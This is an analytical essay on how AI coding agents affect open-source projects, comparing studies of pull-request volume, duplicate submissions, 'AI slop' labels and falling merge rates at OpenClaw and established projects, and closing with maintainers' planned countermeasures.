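Burtch then measured similarity in two ways, by comparing the literal text of the code and by comparing an AI model's representation of what the code is meant to do. The text became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but the approaches showed no significant change. The same was true among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of newcomers doesn't explain the result. Contests with more AI-written comments had slightly more similar approaches, but this effect was about half as large as the one for text. The text converged most in routine parts such as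 variable names and loading data, and the choice of machine-learning methods wasn't affected.

Burtch argues that people still make the decisions they care about and leave the rest to the model. This fits OpenClaw's identical titles well, since a pull request title is the kind of thing people leave to an agent. Burtch also gives the example of a developer who wants a bug fixed but doesn't care how, and who may leave the method to the model. Many of OpenClaw's contributors probably did this. Kaggle rewards people for beating each other, which gives them a reason to try something different that someone who types "fix this" doesn't have.

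An experiment supports part of this worry. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), people solved programming tasks with or without a language model. On short algorithmic tasks, solutions written with the model's help were much more alike than those written without it, even among correct solutions. System design tasks showed no such effect. The model's help also made solutions correct more often. Most bug fixes are probably closer to the algorithmic tasks, but similar fixes do little harm if they are all correct.

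Models can also produce more variety when people ask for it. *DivAlgo* (2026) measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct approaches a set of solutions contains. Ten identical solutions score 1, and ten completely different ones score 10. Solutions pooled from different models scored 6.69, more than those from the most varied single model. Pooling solutions from three models told to vary their approaches raised the score to 9.53, though adding the other two models to one that already had those instructions brought less benefit for the cost. *Coding Triangle* (2025) also found that several models together covered a wider range of behaviour than any one model, but that human submissions varied more than the models'.

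This supports Bathija's remark that a contributor who has studied the code will prompt differently from one who hasn't. A project should get more varied contributions if its contributors use four agents thoughtfully than if they all paste the same bug report into the same agent.

### What duplicates are good for

Maintainers can learn what matters to users and contributors when several people send the same change. Ten or more people tried to add SearXNG to OpenClaw, and OpenClaw's documentation shows that it now supports SearXNG through a plugin, so they had identified something the project was willing to offer. At Hugging Face, 28 pull requests led the team to identify a probable weakness in how Transformers handles tokenizers, which split text into pieces for a model.

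Several attempts can also improve the fix. Hugging Face found that when an agent combined duplicates, the result was usually better than any single one because the agent could take the cleanest version of each part. But without a way to group them, six fixes for one bug take a maintainer an hour to read at ten minutes each, and at most one will be merged unchanged.

Matching reports from agents are weaker evidence of a bug than matching reports from people who each ran into the problem. If 28 people ask similar models to look for faults, all 28 reports could repeat one plausible mistake, as the models' answers did with Colombian law. Something similar happened at tldraw, where outsiders' agents wrote fixes for bugs that Steve Ruiz's own AI had invented. A maintainer with a pile of matching reports can check whether the fault is real by trying to reproduce it once, which takes much less time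 than reviewing every fix.

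## Whether OpenClaw is typical of open source

Bathija presents OpenClaw's flood of pull requests, with its duplicates and low merge rate, as a preview of where open source is heading. OpenClaw could be an extreme case today and still show what ordinary projects will face in a year or two. But it would be a poor preview if the flood came from something most other projects will never have.

### What sets OpenClaw apart

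OpenClaw became famous unusually quickly. Its first commit was on 25 November 2025, and by mid-February, as Willison (2026) noted, it had more or less appeared in a Super Bowl commercial. Its pull requests rose 1,700-fold between December and February. The rest of open source grew far more slowly. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* counts the pull requests and code uploads that developers send to public projects in other economies, and that total grew by 16% from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. OpenClaw had to recruit maintainers and write rules within weeks, whereas a project that grows over ten years can do both gradually.

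OpenClaw's users also already have an agent, so someone who finds a bug in OpenClaw can ask it to write the fix, while users of most programs need a separate tool. This helps to explain why so many non-developers sent the project code. The agent behind the matplotlib pull request was apparently also running on OpenClaw.

OpenClaw's explicit welcome of AI-written code is less unusual. Most projects with an AI policy allow it, though few are as welcoming as OpenClaw was.

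Sudden fame won't come to most projects, but users with agents probably will. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 17% of GitHub's pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. September's 110 million agent-drafted pull requests were about six times March's number. Those figures imply that the total, including people's own drafts, rose from roughly 108 million to at most 275 million. (Many of these pull requests come from people working on their own projects, so they aren't a count of strangers' contributions.)

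Bathija's prediction therefore depends on how much of the surge in pull requests came from OpenClaw's fame and how much came from agents. OpenClaw's data can't separate the two because both arrived in the same weeks. Projects that received pull requests from agents without becoming famous are better evidence.

### What changed at 294 established projects

Sadia Afroz and colleagues studied such projects in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. (A DDoS, or distributed denial-of-service attack, overwhelms a website with requests.) They chose 294 projects that had at least 5,000 stars, had existed since 2023 or earlier, and had stayed active. OpenClaw was too new to qualify. They collected 1.2 million pull requests from January 2023 to December 2025, excluding those from accounts whose names marked them as bots.

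AI tools had reached all of open source, so the team had no unaffected projects to use for comparison. Instead, it fitted a Bayesian structural time series model to the usual level and weekly variation of each measure in 2023 and 2024, then projected the measure through 2025. The estimated effect is the gap between the projection and what happened. If the model projects 100 pull requests a week and 107 arrive, the estimated effect is +7%.

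| Contributors | Pull requests | Merge rate, relative change | Merge rate, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | +6.80% | −1.06% | about −1 |
| Recurring | +6.91% | −3.45% | about −3 |
| One-time | +5.84% | −18.18% | about −9 |

A one-time contributor here is someone who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue. Their merge rate fell 9 percentage points, which is 18.18% below the projected rate. This implies that maintainers merged about 41% of their pull requests, compared with a projected 50%.

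The 294 projects together received about 520 more pull requests a week than projected, with 497 coming from recurring contributors and only 25 from one-time contributors. One-time contributors sent about 5.5% of all pull requests, whereas first-timers sent at least 48% at OpenClaw, if Bathija's three groups cover everyone. A single project can also greatly affect the total. Kibana, Elastic's tool for displaying data, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase equals about a third of the 520, although some of it might have happened anyway.

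The extra volume was small by OpenClaw's standards, averaging fewer than two pull requests a week per project. At ten minutes per pull request, that is about 18 minutes of reviewing a week. In one February week, OpenClaw received about 42% as many pull requests as all 294 projects combined did in an average week of 2025.

The three merge figures aren't quite consistent. The merge rate reportedly fell by 3 points for recurring contributors and 9 for one-time contributors. Everyone is in one group or the other, and the mix hardly changed, so the overall rate should have fallen by at least 3 points, but the reported fall is 1. This is possibly because the team projected each measure separately. That is a reason to be careful with differences of a point or two, but it could hardly account for a fall of 9.

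The team also ran a placebo test, pretending that the change had come in January 2024 to see whether the method would find an effect that shouldn't exist. It found none in overall pull request volume or merge rate, but it did find effects for issues. The results for issues, including an unexpected 8% drop in their number, are therefore less reliable. The test covered only the overall measures, not the separate figures for one-time contributors, including the 18.18%.

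Even if the gap were reliable, it wouldn't establish that AI caused it. The data don't show who used AI, and Afroz and colleagues acknowledge that other changes in 2025, such as GitHub's growth, could have contributed.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, relied on maintainers to identify bad AI-written contributions. Because maintainers sometimes rename or label such pull requests, the researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for titles containing "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam", and for labels such as "ai-spam" and "rejected ai". After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests, all opened by the end of July 2026.

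These came from 76 repositories, fewer than 1% of those searched. Hugging Face's Transformers had 454 and click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291, together about 42% of the total. Half of the repositories had fewer than five each. The monthly number was no higher than five until August 2025, then rose to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, and stayed at about that level in June and July.

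The true number must be higher. The count leaves out bad pull requests that maintainers closed without renaming or labelling them, and those in projects that use a different word for slop. It may also leave out those closed by bots like Pi's, which closes every newcomer's pull request and may never call any of them slop. People also delete pull requests, and seven of the 1,786 disappeared before the team could read them. The team could check how many matches were wrong, but not how many cases the search had missed.

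The study shows that at least 76 of the 10,000 projects had enough of a problem with slop for maintainers to give it a name. If only one affected project in ten used these words, about 760 would be affected, which would still leave more than 92% without the problem. But nobody knows the real proportion, so the study can't show that slop is rare.

The labels can also be wrong. Contributors disclosed using AI in only 15.5% of the cases, some after a maintainer asked. In 117 cases, the maintainer's stated reason was just that the change looked AI-generated, and in 439 the maintainer gave no reason. Beginners who didn't use AI could have written some of these changes. Raskin and colleagues point out that part of the rise may also reflect the spread of the word "slop".

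Only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests called slop were merged, but this is weak evidence of merge rates in general, since maintainers have little reason to call a pull request slop if they plan to accept it.

### First pull requests at 18 AI projects

dparkmit's analysis of about 143,000 outside pull requests to 18 AI projects covers merge rates in 2026, when the flood at OpenClaw took place. AI projects are also a closer comparison, because their users are more likely than most to have agents. It is one author's work, and Claude fetched the data and did the analysis, though dparkmit describes the method and its weaknesses at length.

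The analysis looks at each person's first pull request to a project. Before 2026, the 18 projects merged between 35% and 83% of these. In 2026, almost all merged less than half. These are decided-only rates. As a share of all the pull requests opened, the figures are lower:

merge rate = decided-only merge rate × (1 − share still waiting)

This changes the ranking of the projects considerably. Where dparkmit's text doesn't give the share of pull requests still waiting for 2026, the last column shows only the highest possible merge rate.

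| Project | Decided-only, all years | Decided-only, 2026 | Still waiting, 2026 | Merge rate, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| diffusers | 69% | 67% | about half | about 34% |
| textgen | 56% | 60% | no figure | at most 60% |
| Dify | about 59% | 47.0% | about a quarter | about 35% |
| llama.cpp | 56.5% | 36.6% | no figure | at most 37% |
| Transformers | 59.8% | 35.8% | no figure | at most 36% |
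| LlamaIndex | 74.5% | 33.4% | no figure | at most 33% |
| Ollama | no figure | 16.0% | 71% | 4.6% |
| aider | no figure | 9.4% | 78% | 2.1% |
| LangChain | 55.8% | 7.1% | no figure | at most 7.1% |
| crewAI | 35.7% | 5.6% | no figure | at most 5.6% |
| open-webui | no figure | 4.0% | 3% | 3.9% |

OpenClaw's merge rate for first-timers, 8.2%, no longer looks unique. If it is a share of all pull requests opened, five of the 18 projects did worse in 2026. If Bathija left out the open ones, three did. Some of the falls were as steep as OpenClaw's too. OpenClaw's overall merge rate fell by about 81% in relative terms, crewAI's first-timer rate by 84% and LangChain's by 87%. (The real falls at crewAI and LangChain were probably larger, because the figures for all years include 2026.)

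But LangChain and open-webui had changed how they work. LangChain reorganised its code and directed much outside work to separate packages, where 77% to 90% of pull requests are still merged. Open-webui gave a small core group more control over decisions and now quickly rejects most newcomers' pull requests. A newcomer to either project faces odds similar to those at OpenClaw, but a flood of AI-written code may not be the reason. dparkmit found no explanation for crewAI's fall.

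dparkmit describes the general decline as arriving at the turn of the year. The analysis can't date it that precisely, because it compares everything before 1 January 2026 with everything after. A decline that began in mid-2025 would also show up as a difference between the two periods.

### Comparing the merge rates

Hoshikawa and colleagues studied newcomers' attempts at beginner tasks in popular projects over a longer period, from July 2021 to June 2025. They collected outcomes five months after it ended, so maintainers had time to answer even the last pull requests.

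| Source | Whose pull requests | Earlier merge rate | Later merge rate | Pull requests still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bathija | Everyone's at OpenClaw | about 48% | under 9.3% | not stated |
| Afroz and colleagues | One-time contributors' at 294 projects | about 50%, projected | about 41%, 2025 | not stated |
| Hoshikawa and colleagues | Newcomers' beginner tasks at 37 projects | 61.9%, year to June 2023 | 42.2%, year to June 2025 | counted as unmerged |
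| dparkmit | First pull requests to 18 AI projects | 35% to 83%, before 2026 | 4% to 67%, 2026 | left out |

All of these rates fell, except at a few of dparkmit's projects. Newcomers to established projects still did several times better than newcomers to OpenClaw. Different denominators don't fully explain this gap, since Hoshikawa's 42.2% is based on the strictest count, which treats open pull requests as failures.

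However, low merge rates are far from universal. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* reports that in the scientific projects around Galaxy, pull requests about checking installations and upgrades had the lowest merge rate of any type, at 76.44%. AI-written code can also have a high merge rate. Willison searched GitHub in 2025 for pull requests from Claude Code, Copilot, Codex and Google's Jules, and found that 1.9 million of 2.3 million, about 82%, had been merged. As with AIDev, many of these agents' users were probably working on their own projects.

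OpenClaw is unusual mainly in how much of its workload came from strangers. If the established projects had merged only 8.2% of one-time contributors' pull requests, as OpenClaw did with first-timers, their overall merge rate would have been less than two percentage points below its 2025 level, because one-time contributors sent so few. A project's overall merge rate can fall below 10% only if strangers send most of the pull requests or maintainers also reject those from regular contributors.

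### Does volume explain the falls?

Pull requests have become easier to open, but GitHub points out that they are no quicker for a person to review. If maintainers can merge only 50 pull requests a month and the number arriving rises from 100 to 200, the merge rate falls from 50% to 25%, even if the new ones are just as good.

A growing backlog alone wouldn't lower a decided-only rate. If maintainers left the extra 100 pull requests open, they would still have merged 50 of the 100 they decided on, or 50%. Where dparkmit found that this rate fell, maintainers must have turned down a larger share of the pull requests they decided on, or closed some without reading them. Higher volume could still have caused this if it made maintainers less patient.

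dparkmit considered volume and rejected it as the general explanation. Outside pull requests were arriving at two to three times the 2025 pace at most of the 18 projects, while the number of people who could merge them had stayed about the same. But by dparkmit's account, the rates fell least at vLLM and sglang, the two busiest projects. (This can only refer to projects whose rates fell, since textgen's rose.) At continue, the number of outside pull requests halved, and the first-timer rate still fell by more than 30 percentage points.

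The continue project shows that a merge rate can collapse without a surge in pull requests. The two busiest projects are weaker evidence, because a project that has always been busy may have enough reviewers to cope. A better test would compare the growth in pull requests per reviewer across projects, but 18 projects is a small sample for that.

vLLM is also among the projects where Raskin and colleagues found pull requests that maintainers had called slop. Maintainers there were dealing with some bad AI-written contributions, but newcomers' chances hardly suffered compared with other AI projects. At Transformers, which had the most slop in Raskin's data, the first-timer rate fell from 59.8% to 35.8%.

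Afroz and colleagues treat higher volume and lower merge rates as two signs of the same pressure, but the increase in one-time contributors' pull requests was too small to explain the fall in their merge rate by itself. If maintainers had merged as many of these pull requests as projected, the 5.84% increase would have lowered the merge rate by about 5.5%. It actually fell by 18.18%, so maintainers merged about 13% fewer than projected. Either the pull requests got worse, or maintainers became stricter or had less time for one-time contributors. A lack of time could still be an effect of volume, since recurring contributors were sending almost 500 extra pull requests a week and maintainers may have dealt with those first.

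Most of the decline that Hoshikawa found in newcomers' merge rate came too early for autonomous agents to explain it. The rate had already fallen to 48.5% in the year to June 2024, about two thirds of the total decline, while the earliest pull requests Willison could find from the four agents date from between February and May 2025. ChatGPT was available throughout the decline, so AI may still have played some part. The decline also varied by task. Between the year to June 2023 and the year to June 2025, the merge rate for bug fixes dropped from 83.5% to 45.9%, while the rate for features stayed at about 55%.

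This earlier decline also matters for the 18.18% figure, because Afroz's model uses 2023 and 2024 as its baseline. If one-time contributors' chances were already getting worse in those years, part of the fall in 2025 may continue an older trend.

More people may also be contributing for reasons unrelated to agents. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes an increasingly global community and links its growth to new difficulties. AI World, which tracks contributions to critical open-source projects, found that human-authored contributions rose from around 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months, though AI tools probably helped with many of them. Human-authored contributions then fell for two months in a row from March 2026.

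All three wider studies may underestimate what is happening now. Afroz's data end in December 2025, before most of the slop that Raskin found. Raskin's and dparkmit's data end in July 2026, before agents reached 40% of GitHub's pull requests.

### What maintainers expect to do about it

In the preview, Bathija also writes that projects will need to respond with sender reputation. Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers and listed 11 measures against unwanted AI-written contributions. They then asked 229 maintainers and other contributors how likely their projects were to adopt each one.

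| Measure | Likely or very likely |
| --- | --- |
| Stricter automated tests | 73% |
| Closing pull requests with obvious warning signs, without review | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their changes | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Asking contributors to explain their plans before review | 62% |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's purpose | 60% |
| Flagging risky behaviour, such as bursts of pull requests | 58% |
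| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | 43% |
| Requiring verified identity or endorsement | 39% |
| Sharing triage among more people | 34% |

Endorsement, the approach Vouch takes, came second to last. Maintainers in the interviews described it as a lot of work. The flagging measure, which includes some reputation signals such as account age, had more support. Respondents were most divided on AI reviewers (the survey's example was Greptile), with 48% calling them likely and 39% calling them unlikely or very unlikely.

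The survey measures intentions, and people annoyed by AI-written contributions may have been more willing to answer. The respondents also came mostly from the researchers' contacts and the 294 established projects, where strangers send a small share of the work. A project in OpenClaw's position would have much more to gain from checking who its contributors are.
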